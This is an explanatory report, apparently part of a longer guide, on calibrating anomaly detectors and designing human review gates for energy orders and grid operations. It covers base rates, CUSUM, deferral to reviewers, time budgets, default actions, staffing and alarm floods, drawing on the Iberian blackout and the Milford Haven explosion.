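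This kind of calibration fixes the false-alarm rate, but p also depends on the base rate. Even if only 0.1% of sound orders score as high as this one, the order may not be harmful, because about 100 sound orders a day would score that high on the invented platform. In Bahi and Masrur's test, 3.7% of the messages scored contained an error, and the detector caught 81.4% of those at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a precision of about 76%. If one order in 100,000 were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 0.08%.

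The hardest part for an energy company is finding enough confirmed cases. The hypothetical platform has 365 harmful orders a year to calibrate with. An exchange that has two serious errors a year would need more than 180 years to collect as many, and the market would have changed long before then. Rule-based labels, like those on the Californian settlement records, can't replace confirmed cases because nobody has confirmed them.

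### Waiting for more evidence

The detector described so far evaluates each item separately. Some problems become visible only over time, such as a meter that drifts or a trader whose orders grow a little every day. A sequential test adds up weak evidence across observations and raises an alert when the total is high enough.

The best-known version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each new observation, the program divides the observation's likelihood if something has changed by its likelihood if nothing has, and takes the logarithm. The result is positive when the observation fits the change better and negative when it fits normal operation better. The program adds each result to a running total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alert when it reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and five observations contribute −1, +0.5, +2, −0.5 and +2. The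 total goes 0, 0.5, 2.5, 2.0, 4.0, so the alert comes at the fifth observation, even though none of the five would have reached the threshold alone.

Hoseinpour, Shekhar and Dvorkin (2026), in *Outage Identification from Electricity Market Data*, used a statistical test called CUSUM to detect a power-line failure from public data on prices and demand. A trader could use such an alert to buy cover before the grid operator announces the outage. They simulated a simplified version of PJM, a large American electricity market, with a new price every five minutes. Their detector is built on a model of the market rather than learned from data, and it assumes the trader knows the generators' costs.

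| Alert threshold | Chance of a false alarm within 17 days | Median delay after the outage | Correct line identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% | 1 h 20 min | 54.5% |
| 30 | 34.6% | 4 h 5 min | 69.4% |
| 50 | 7.6% | 6 h 30 min | 76.4% |
| 60 | 3.0% | 7 h 45 min | 78.7% |

Hoseinpour and colleagues illustrate their method with a run in which the alert came after 25 minutes at a threshold of 50. The median at that threshold is six and a half hours, so the example makes the method look faster than it typically is. They also write that a threshold of 50 gives about one false alarm every 250 hours, which is hard to reconcile with a 7.6% chance of a false alarm in 17 days (more than 400 hours). The 250-hour figure probably leaves out the runs that had no false alarm.

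The cost model can help choose a row. Suppose that a false alarm costs €20,000 and an outage occurs every 17 days. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 lowers the chance of a false alarm by 4.6 percentage points, which is worth €920, but lengthens the delay by about 2.3 hours on average. The higher threshold therefore pays only if each hour of delay costs less than about €400. For a trader exposed to a price spike, an hour's delay probably costs much more.

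CUSUM is the fastest possible test under its assumptions, which may not hold. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) warns that it may perform worse when the noise isn't normally distributed, and electricity prices have many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Other sequential tests work directly with probabilities. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) describes one that recalculates the probability of an incident as network data arrive and sets the alert threshold from the relative costs of the errors, much as the formulas above do.

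### Choosing which cases go to a person

The cost model uses a single reviewer hit rate for all orders, but a reviewer may be excellent at spotting an extra zero and poor at judging whether a wind farm's forecast makes sense. Methods known as learning to defer estimate, for each case, whether the program or the person is more likely to be right.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the basic rule that the program hands a case to a person when the person's chance of being correct is at least as high as the probability of the program's own best answer. If the reviewer is correct in about 90% of similar cases, the program hands over a case when its best answer has a probability of 60%, but decides the case itself when that probability is 97%.

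This rule treats all errors as equally bad, so it gives the wrong answer for rare, expensive events. Under the platform's strict setting, the order behind an average alert has a 0.79% chance of being harmful. The program is therefore 99.2% likely to be right if it calls the order sound, while the reviewer is right about 95% of the time, so the basic rule would not send the order to the reviewer. But passing the order costs €7,900 on average, and reviewing it costs only €2,300. A gate for energy transactions therefore needs a version of the rule that takes costs into account, such as the one in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). The paper tests its method on fraud alerts, with limits on how many cases each reviewer could take. The method requires an explicit cost for each error, so the company still has to estimate L and H.

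Energy researchers have tested a simpler version, in which a program hands off its least certain cases. Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks*, trained programs to identify the type of a grid fault from voltages at a few points. On two simulated networks, the programs were right 90% to 92% of the time. Handing off the least certain 13% to 16% of cases raised their accuracy on the rest to 99%. On a third network, handing off 4% was enough. The cases handed off would go to a slower diagnostic method, which Phung and colleagues did not test. Many of these cases were high-impedance faults, which barely change the voltage, so a person looking at the same voltages might do no better.

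How often a program should ask for advice depends on the penalty for asking. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that can use another program's forecast but incurs a penalty each time, measured in the same units as squared forecast error. On data from Jena, it used another program's forecast every time when there was no penalty, 60.6% of the time at a penalty of 0.8, and never at the highest penalty, 6.4. On data from Delhi, it did so in only 8 of 472 rounds. The advisers were programs, which don't get tired or impatient as human reviewers can.

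A reviewer's accuracy can change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% late in the morning. In the cost model, the same drop would raise f from 0.17 to 0.28. With the other figures unchanged, the lower limit of the review zone would rise from 0.44% to 0.68%, leaving little margin below the platform's precision of 0.79%. Mou and colleagues' method tracks a reviewer's recent results and sends fewer cases when accuracy drops. In image-recognition tests with simulated reviewers, it improved the combined accuracy of reviewer and program by up to 3.32 percentage points. However, it measures the reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it sends, so if it stops sending them, it can't detect that the reviewer has recovered.

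### When the losses are guesses

The limits from the formulas look exact, but L is usually a guess because serious errors are rare and differ enormously in size. The mistaken Finnish offer of November 2023 would have cost the seller about €29 million, 29 times the L in the example, if all 5,787 MW had sold at −€500 in each of the ten hours. If L were €10 million, the review zone would run from 0.017% to 1.8%, and even the platform's sensitive setting would justify review. If L were €100,000, the zone would run from 1.6% to 64%, and neither setting would justify review.

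Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations*, show how hard it is to get a solid figure for the cost of each error. They fed the errors of a learned attack detector into the calculation that decides which generators run, with a penalty for each miss and each false alarm. They set the penalties by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the lowest operating cost, rather than by measurement. The best savings were about 0.2% on one dataset and 0.07% on the other. A penalty chosen this way suits the optimisation but may be far from what a missed attack would cost.

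A more robust approach is to calculate how large L must be for review to pay for itself. The break-even value is about €209,000 for the platform's strict setting and about €1.75 million for the sensitive one. A risk manager who can't say whether a bad order would cost €500,000 or €5 million can still say with some confidence that it would cost more than €209,000. That is enough to justify the strict setting, but it leaves the sensitive one undecided.

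### When errors come together

The cost model treats alerts as independent of one another. But a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, averaging about 100 false alarms a day, could mean roughly 100 every day, or none for 49 days and 5,000 on the fiftieth, when a data feed fails. A reviewer who can easily handle 100 a day would be overwhelmed on the fiftieth day.

In Bahi and Masrur's small-scale simulation, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5% in quiet periods but rose to 16.74% for correct values in the same 15-minute step as a wrong one. The detector checks values against each other, so one wrong value makes the others look wrong. False alarms therefore tend to occur alongside real problems, when the reviewer has the least time for them.

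Using several detectors helps less when they make the same mistakes. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful orders, both will miss 1% of them if their errors are independent, but 10% if their errors are identical. Bahi and Masrur also tested a detector that compared each forecast with those of five separately trained models. It found only 19.4% of the forecaster's natural errors in predicting consumption, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. A reviewer who looks only at the data the detector used also tends to repeat its mistakes, so h may be much lower for the harmful orders that matter most.

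The cost of wrongly stopping an order can also depend on how many others are stopped at the same time. Wrongly stopping one 20 MW order may cost its owner €20,000. Wrongly stopping 50 of them in the same hour removes 1,000 MW from the market and may change the price for everyone, so the total cost would be more than 50 times H.

### When someone is trying to get through

Calibration assumes that future harmful orders will resemble past ones. This assumption is less reliable for attacks and manipulation than for typing errors, because attackers and manipulators learn from experience, and someone who knows or guesses the threshold can deliberately make orders that differ from past ones. An attacker can also split one large order into many small ones, each with a low score and a small L.

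Many detectors are weak against attacks that proceed slowly. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested attacks that falsify grid data a little more at each step, with every detector set to a 5% false alarm target. Detection got worse for the slowest changes. On a simulated grid with 118 nodes, the better of two tests caught 48% of attacks at a slow rate of change, and the standard check for bad measurements caught none of them. A rule that compares each order with the previous day's, like Nord Pool's yellow flag, probably has a similar weakness. A trader who raised the volume by 3% a day would look normal every morning, but after 50 days would be offering more than four times the original volume.

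Training a detector on known kinds of anomaly helps it catch only those kinds. When Bahi and Masrur left slow drifts out of the training data, their detector's score for finding them fell from 0.90 to 0.24 (1 is perfect). The detector was also poor at recognising old messages replayed by an attacker or a fault, even after training on them, because a replayed message is internally consistent.

An adaptive attacker also makes p depend on the gate. If the platform stops reviewing a type of order because its alerts have been worthless for a year, that type becomes the best place to hide an attack. A hard limit on order size avoids this problem because it caps L regardless of the score. The platform could combine such a limit with occasional reviews of randomly chosen orders, which would rarely catch anything but would keep attackers from relying on any type of order going unchecked.

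## Setting the time limit and the default action

Even a good reviewer can't help if the decision comes too late. A company can check for this in advance by adding up the time a review takes and comparing it with the time before harm begins. It also has to choose what the gate does if nobody has decided by then.

### Adding up the minutes

Each of the seven steps in a review takes some of the available time. In the earlier example, a supplier's trader ordered 100 MWh at 17:10, the detector held the order, and the market closed at 17:30. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for a reviewer at the desk and a reviewer in a meeting.

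| Step | At the desk | In a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the program scores the order | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Notification: the alert reaches the reviewer's screen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noticing: the reviewer sees it | 2 | 15 |
| Understanding: the reviewer finds out why the order is so large | 5 | 5 |
| Deciding | 2 | 2 |
| Acting: the reviewer releases the order | 1 | 1 |
| Response: the order reaches the market and finds a seller | 2 | 2 |
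| Total | 13 | 26 |
| Left over from 20 minutes | 7 | −6 |

If no time is left for review, the gate must have an automatic action, or the company must prevent the problem before the order reaches the gate. Here the program could release the 60 MWh that the supplier usually buys. The company could also ask the trader to confirm any unusual volume before submitting the order, because the trader knows whether the volume is correct and is already looking at the screen.

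The response step also shortens the time limit. If the default is to release the order, the program has to do so by 17:28 to leave two minutes for finding a seller. The company might choose an earlier limit if prices tend to rise towards the close. It should also plan for a slow review, say the slowest in 20, because the average review time doesn't show how long reviews take on afternoons when the reviewer is away or has other alerts waiting.

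The reviewer's deadline depends on whether the review or the hold comes first. If the review comes first, the reviewer has to act before a harmful transaction takes effect, whereas if the hold comes first, the reviewer has until the delay starts to damage a sound transaction. For the supplier's order, an automatic hold gives the reviewer 20 minutes instead of almost no time.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

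Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power less than 90 seconds after voltages began their final rise. The table's times from the first large disconnection to the loss of the alternating-current lines come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The first and last rows come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the same investigation.

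| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltages start to rise at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 77 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
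| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The cause was high voltage. Grid operators keep voltage down by having equipment absorb reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when large plants cut output by about 500 MW in the first 48 seconds, they also absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the generation near Granada was absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) just before it disconnected. The disconnection raised the voltage at other plants, and their protective relays then disconnected them too.

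Control-room staff could have lowered the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the grid was oscillating and the voltage was sometimes too low. They had to switch the reactors by hand, and ENTSO-E concluded that they could not connect the rest in time. An operator who needed 10 seconds to notice the rise, 30 to understand it, 15 to decide and 10 to switch a reactor would have taken 65 seconds, not counting any delay in the measurements or equipment. The first large disconnection came after 57 seconds, and the next followed 19 seconds later.

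Albustami and Taha cite the full report's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts its reactive power automatically, such as suitably controlled generators or direct-current links, could have limited the voltage rise. The investigators recommended that shunt reactors switch automatically and that generators respond to the voltage itself.

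The relays acted automatically, using fixed settings rather than learned detectors. Each disconnected its own plant to protect it from high voltage, which raised the voltage elsewhere. Some relays had lower thresholds than the rules allowed, or tripped without a delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation. The designer of an automatic action therefore has to check what happens when many devices take it at once.

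People did have time earlier that day, since ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, two hours before the collapse. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), funded by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. It notes that the programs operators use to assess the grid often refresh every five or ten minutes, so after several quick switches the assessment may be out of date. Operators can trigger a new calculation, but the time budget should include the wait for the result. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had.

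Albustami and Taha propose a check that would use those earlier hours. For each possible event, such as a plant trip or an operator connecting a line, their program calculates whether the voltage at any relay would pass its limit before the voltage controls could respond. It uses a physical model of the grid rather than machine learning. In simulations that included a 2,000-node grid, it flagged every event that led to a further trip within the relays' reaction time. An alert like this could hold a planned switching command while an operator still had minutes to decide whether to proceed.

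### How nuclear engineers decide when to rely on a person

Nuclear safety engineers have argued for decades about how soon after an accident begins they can count on an operator to act. WENRA (2021), an association of European nuclear regulators, sets the minimum at 30 minutes. Until then, safety functions must work automatically or passively, because control-room staff need time to understand the situation. The system that shuts down the reactor has four to six seconds to do so. A plant may rely on earlier operator action only if there is a justification and staff regularly practise clear procedures for it in a full simulator.

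The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets different minimum times for operator actions depending on how often engineers expect an event. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the times from the 1994 edition.

| Expected frequency at one reactor | Diagnosis | One simple action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 2 min | 7 min |
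| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 4 min | 14 min |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 min | 6 min | 26 min |

ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) gives response times for events in which the reactor has already shut down automatically. Hold before review divides the work in the same way, since the program makes the urgent stop and the person works out what to do next. Each extra switch or valve adds a minute to the operator's time, but diagnosis takes up most of the total, as it probably would in a review of an energy order.

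The minutes come from simulator crews, and Lee and colleagues describe them as estimates at the 95% level. The evidence for the differences between the rows is weaker. In an early simulator study published by NRC, the US nuclear regulator, 24 groups of operators from three utilities performed ten exercises. They generally responded within the times in a draft standard. The draft allowed more time in some cases because of the severity of the event, but the operators' response times were not systematically related to severity. Moieni, Spurgin and Spurgin (1992), in *Use of simulator data on operator response times*, re-evaluated newer simulator recordings to support a revision.

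In 1995, NRC's safety advisers recommended against using the revised standard to decide when plants must automate an action, because they could not review its technical basis. They repeated the concern in NRC's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). NRC had started looking for a time criterion in 1978 and closed the matter in 2000 without one, relying on better training, simulators and emergency procedures. An early cost estimate, described in NRC's *Item B-17*, assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts under high stress and once in 1,000 later on, and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. These assumptions had very large uncertainties, so a company shouldn't use them as reviewer error rates.

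Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant designer, think the usual 30-minute assumption is too cautious. Their example is a break in a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling system. Korean plants assume that nobody acts for 30 minutes, which makes the calculated consequences worse. The standard would give seven minutes. The NRC accepted ten minutes at an American plant that classed the same break as a rarer event, although the standard gives 14 for that class. The "minimum time" for this accident therefore ranges from seven to 30 minutes, depending on how engineers classify it and how much caution they add.

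NRC's method of checking a proposed time may be the more useful precedent for a review gate. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes the Salem plant in New Jersey. The plant's owner assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling system to another mode after a small leak. NRC found too little evidence that they could do it if a certain valve failed to close. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and the analysis had left out plausible operator errors. An energy company would repeat the mistake if it timed its reviewers only on obvious typing errors, with every data feed working and the trader answering the phone at once.

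The same notice cites the standard's principle that operators may perform a safety action only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. For a trading company, this would mean that one mistaken click must not be able to release an order large enough to bankrupt the company. A fixed volume limit or a second approval could prevent that.

The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time manual actions require. Energy companies would do better to copy those methods than the old table, because review times vary widely. A trader may need 30 seconds to see that an entry of 200 should have been 20, while a reviewer at home on a Sunday may need half an hour just to log in.

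### What happens when nobody decides

Each default action makes a different error more likely.

| Default | Result | Likely error | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The item proceeds | A harmful item gets through | Waiting is expensive and mistakes are small or easy to correct |
| Cancel | The item lapses | A sound item never takes effect | The sender can easily submit it again, or a mistake would be disastrous |
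| Keep the last safe value | The old price or setpoint stays in force | The old value no longer suits the situation | The market or equipment needs some value at all times |
| Escalate | Another person gets the alert | The decision comes too late | There is plenty of time and the other person is available |

Nord Pool's yellow flag defaults to release, while select-before-operate defaults to cancellation. A pipeline rule also defaults to stopping, because staff must shut down if they can't explain a reading within 10 minutes. Australia's review of flagged electricity prices has a 30-minute limit.

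The Iberian blackout shows the danger of keeping an old value. The direct-current link to France ran in a mode that held its power constant, and Power Magazine reports that it kept exporting power from Spain until it disconnected at 12:33:24. A steady export was reasonable while Spain had power to spare, but by then thousands of megawatts of generation had gone offline. A "last safe value" therefore needs an expiry time or a rule that checks whether the conditions that made it safe still hold.

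Escalating an unanswered alert to a second person only postpones the choice of a default action. That person also needs time to notice and understand the alert, so the gate needs a second time limit and a final default in case they don't answer either.

The cost model can also determine whether an order should be released or cancelled by default. With the earlier figures and no reviewer, cancelling costs less than releasing only when the probability of harm exceeds 1.96%. An average alert under the platform's strict setting has a 0.79% probability of harm, so the best default for that order is release, even though it's worth reviewing. The gate could release unreviewed orders when the probability of harm is below 1.96% and cancel them when it is above.

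The default action matters far more when the review team is overloaded. Suppose the hypothetical platform's reviewer reaches only half of the day's 101 alerts before their time limits expire, and harmful orders are as likely as sound ones to go unreviewed. The reviewer is as accurate as before on the orders they see.

| | All alerts reviewed | Half reviewed, the rest released | Half reviewed, the rest cancelled |
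|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged harmful orders stopped | 90% | 45% | 95% |
| Flagged sound orders stopped | 5% | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| Average daily cost | €430,000 | €715,000 | €1,315,000 |

With cancellation as the default, the platform would lose more than the €1,000,000 a day it would lose with no gate. It would stop about 53 sound orders a day, 50 of them without review. With release as the default, more than half of the harmful orders that the detector caught would still go through. In both cases, the default determines the outcome of as many orders as the reviewer does, although the company would probably describe the process as human review.

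If the gate releases orders by default when time runs out, it should record timeouts separately from approvals so that a manager can see how many orders went through unread. This default also gives an attacker a reason to send a harmful order when reviewers are busiest, or to keep them busy with other alerts.

### A legal limit on holding payments

The UK rule for delaying suspicious bank payments could serve as a model for settlement payments. Normally the money must reach the recipient's account by the end of the business day after the bank receives the order. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to delay certain outgoing payments for up to four business days after receiving the order, according to the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, the normal deadline is the end of Friday and the extended one is the end of the following Wednesday,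 if there are no public holidays. CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* calls the extension "a further 72 hours", but the three extra business days take longer than that when they span a weekend.

By the end of the next business day, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. In the example, it has until the end of Friday to find those grounds and until Wednesday to investigate further. A high anomaly score that nobody has examined would be a weak basis for suspicion. The delay must also be no longer than necessary (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024), so the bank can use the full four business days only if it needs them.

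A bank may use a payment delay only to decide whether to execute the payment, according to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). The regulations also cover how the bank must notify the payer and its liability for charges or interest the payer incurs. A bank can also refuse a payment order, but it generally has to tell the customer why, according to a Treasury note reproduced by Addleshaw Goddard.

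An energy settlement company could copy the banking rule's early deadline for finding grounds, its later deadline for a decision and its duty to notify. The company would have to change who receives compensation, because the company waiting for the money bears most of the cost of a held settlement payment. At 5% interest, extending the deadline from Friday to Wednesday would cost the recipient of €1 million about €685. The trigger would also have to be broader. The banking rule covers fraud and dishonesty, but a settlement payment may be wrong because of a faulty meter. The banking rule would not authorize the settlement company to delay a payment, so the company would need its own authority, perhaps in the market's rules.

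Evidence of the British rule's effects is harder to find than its wording. RPC, which reviews the British government's impact assessments, gave an opinion on the forecast of those effects, but a forecast can't show how much fraud the delays have prevented or how many legitimate payments they have held up. An energy company that adopts a similar limit should record both from the first day.

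## Staffing the review and limiting alerts

A time limit only works if a reviewer is free when an alert arrives. How often one is free depends on the number of alerts, the length of each review and the number of people on duty. A company can estimate how long alerts will wait before it hires anyone, and it may find that cutting alerts helps more than adding reviewers.

### How many reviewers a gate needs

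The invented platform's sensitive setting raises about 1,001 alerts a day. At three minutes each, they take 50 hours of work, so on average 2.085 people would be busy at any moment. Engineers call this figure the offered load, a. Two reviewers working around the clock could not keep up, since they have only 48 hours a day in total. Three have enough time, but alerts arrive irregularly, so some have to wait.

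The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish telephone engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, gives the chance that all c reviewers are busy when an alert arrives:

chance of waiting = B / (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

B = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

Each term in A is the relative weight of a situation in which at least one reviewer is free, starting with no alerts in progress, then one alert, and so on. B is the total weight of the situations in which every reviewer is busy, however long the queue. With three reviewers, A is 1 + 2.085 + 2.174 = 5.26 and B is 1.51 × 3.28 = 4.96, so 49% of alerts have to wait.

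If s is the average review time, the chance that an alert in the queue waits longer than t is e^(−(c − a)t/s). With three reviewers, 22% of queued alerts wait longer than five minutes. Since 49% of alerts have to queue, that is about 11% of all alerts. The table gives the results for other teams, including those handling the 101 alerts a day that the strict setting produces.

| Alerts a day | Reviewers | Share of time busy | Alerts that wait at all | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 5 minutes |
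|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 3 | 70% | 49% | 1.6 min | 11% |
| 1,001 | 4 | 52% | 20% | 0.3 min | 0.8% |
| 101 | 1 | 21% | 21% | 0.8 min | 6% |
| 101 | 2 | 11% | 2% | 2 seconds | 0.1% |

A fourth reviewer would be idle almost half the time, which a manager may find hard to justify, but that idle time keeps the waits short. Staffing one post day and night takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. The strict setting, with one reviewer, therefore needs about five people, and the sensitive setting, with four, needs about 20.

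Three minutes per review may be optimistic. In *Control Room of the Future*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of two operators during training at AEMO, which runs Australia's main electricity market and grid. One operator took 2.5 minutes to investigate an alarm about a tripped line and switched between windows 14 times. A task that combined an alarm with a change to the grid's operating limits took 6.5 minutes. Two operators in a training room are not enough to establish an average. But if every review took 6.5 minutes instead of three, a single reviewer with 101 alerts a day would leave 30% of them waiting over five minutes, up from 6%.

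### Why real waits are longer

Alerts at a trading company violate Erlang C's assumptions that alerts arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Traders send many of their orders shortly before a deadline, and one faulty data feed can make hundreds of valid orders look anomalous at once.

Suppose 50 of the strict setting's 101 alerts arrive in the hour before the day-ahead auction closes at noon. Reviewing them would take two and a half hours, but the only reviewer has one hour. Averaged over the day, that reviewer would still be busy only 21% of the time.

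A sudden burst is worse. If 20 alerts arrive together and three reviewers take exactly three minutes over each, 14 of the alerts wait more than five minutes. A fourth reviewer reduces that number only to 12. When the data feed in the earlier example fails and produces 5,000 false alarms, four reviewers would need more than two and a half days to get through them, so hiring more reviewers can't realistically solve that problem.

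### What the alarm standards recommend

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly in alarms that sound when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Three documents set the usual benchmarks. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, was first published in 1999 and is now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 builds on EEMUA 191, and IEC 62682 is the international counterpart, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021).

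*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces EEMUA's ratings for one operator. It adds its own labels for 2–5 and 10–20 alarms because EEMUA's guide didn't label those ranges.

| Alarms in 10 minutes | As a long-run average | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1–2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
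| 2–5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5–10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10–20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20–100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, all three documents give about 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long run. On the platform's sensitive setting, three reviewers would each get 14 alerts an hour, and four would each get 10. On the strict setting, the single reviewer would get about four.

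The evidence behind these numbers is modest. Chemical Engineering says the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The best support for the upset limit comes from an earlier study that Reising and Montgomery describe. Researchers timed operators on video during simulator training and estimated that responding to an alarm took about 49 seconds. Other research suggests that people shouldn't be busy more than 80% of the time, so an operator could handle roughly one alarm a minute, or ten in ten minutes. A reviewer who needs three minutes per order could handle only two or three in ten minutes, so an energy company shouldn't copy the limit of ten.

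Reising and Montgomery also measured 37 operator consoles, mainly at North American refineries and chemical plants. About a third averaged under one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter averaged one to two. The sample was probably better than typical, because companies had data more readily available for their good consoles. Every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 of the 37 had at least one with more than 100. These bursts are good evidence that alarms cluster strongly, because a period with 100 alarms would practically never occur if alarms arrived independently at an average of two per ten minutes.

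### The explosion at Milford Haven

The consultancy exida describes an alarm flood as a period when alarms come faster than an operator can manage, for example ten or more in ten minutes. On 24 July 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received alarms at about 25 times that rate.

A thunderstorm had disturbed the plant that morning. As operators tried to keep it running, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel overfilled, a pipe downstream broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded at 13:23, about five hours after the trouble began. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

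The operators needed to notice that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the screens had no overview that would have made this obvious, and that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* says that most of the plant's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, though many were only informative. The ranking therefore did little to help the operators find the few alarms that mattered.

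Besides the flood of alarms, HSE lists as causes poor maintenance, an unassessed modification to the plant and the decision to keep running the unit when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of understanding the problem, but the valve would still have been shut. HSE recommended making safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish and limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor. It also recommended that the plant's ultimate safety not depend on someone responding to an alarm. For an energy company, that means keeping hard volume limits and automatic protection even when it has a good review team.

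A high alarm rate can also do damage before an emergency. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998 and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. The control room operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, and routinely ignored them.

### Cutting alerts before they reach a person

The cheapest remedy is to remove alerts that nobody needs. Human Factors 101 suggests asking whether an alarm is needed, what the operator should do about it, what happens if nobody responds, and how much time there is to respond. An alert that nobody can act on should be recorded in a log instead. *Machine Learning Pipelines for Intelligent Alarm Management in Power Systems* (Mitrentsis, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that some European grid operators record hundreds of thousands of events a day, and that many events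 and alarms require no action. The Australian grid company Transgrid is reducing its alarm volumes first and plans to add intelligent alarm processing later. This order is sensible because a program trained on records full of unnecessary alarms would learn from those alarms too.

Many useless alerts are repeats. A simple battery temperature alarm set at 45°C sounds three times if the readings go 45, 44, 45, 44, 46. Engineers prevent these repeats with a dead band. In the simulated chemical plant of *OperAItor* (2026), a high alarm starts when the measurement reaches its limit but clears only when it has fallen a set amount below that limit. With a dead band of 2°C, the battery's alarm would sound once and stay on until the temperature fell below 43°C.

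The next remedy is to group alerts that have the same cause. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives an example from computer-generated security data in which the researchers knew which events were attacks. Each day, 422,509 events produced 4,732 detector signals, which software combined into 85 alerts. At three minutes each, the separate signals would have taken 237 hours to review and the combined alerts just over four. A combined alert probably takes longer to check than a single signal, so the true saving is smaller, but it would still be very large.

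Grouping requires some idea of which alarms belong together. *LMT* (2026) learns this from the order of alarms in written records. In its simulated plant, alarms about the feed tended to come before alarms in the reactor, and trouble in the distillation column could lead to safety shutdowns further on. An operator who sees all of these at once could start by checking the feed. But this order doesn't prove cause, and if a sensor reports late, the true cause could appear at the end of the list.

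For the 5,000 false alarms from a failed data feed, the reviewer should see one alert that names the feed and the time it failed. The company still has to decide what to do with the 5,000 orders, and releasing them all with one click would also release any harmful order among them. The program should therefore take out orders that are suspicious for another reason, such as a volume above the unit's capacity, and show them separately.

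Once alerts are grouped, they need to be ranked. The second edition of IEC 62682 (IEC, 2022) has separate entries for the allowable response time and the consequence threshold, and reviewers need both to order their queue. Suppose reviewing order A would prevent an expected loss of €8,000 and its market closes in 25 minutes, while reviewing order B would prevent an expected loss of €3,000 and its market closes in four minutes. A reviewer who starts with B has time for both, but one who starts with A because the loss is larger finishes after three minutes and has only one minute left, which is too little to review B.

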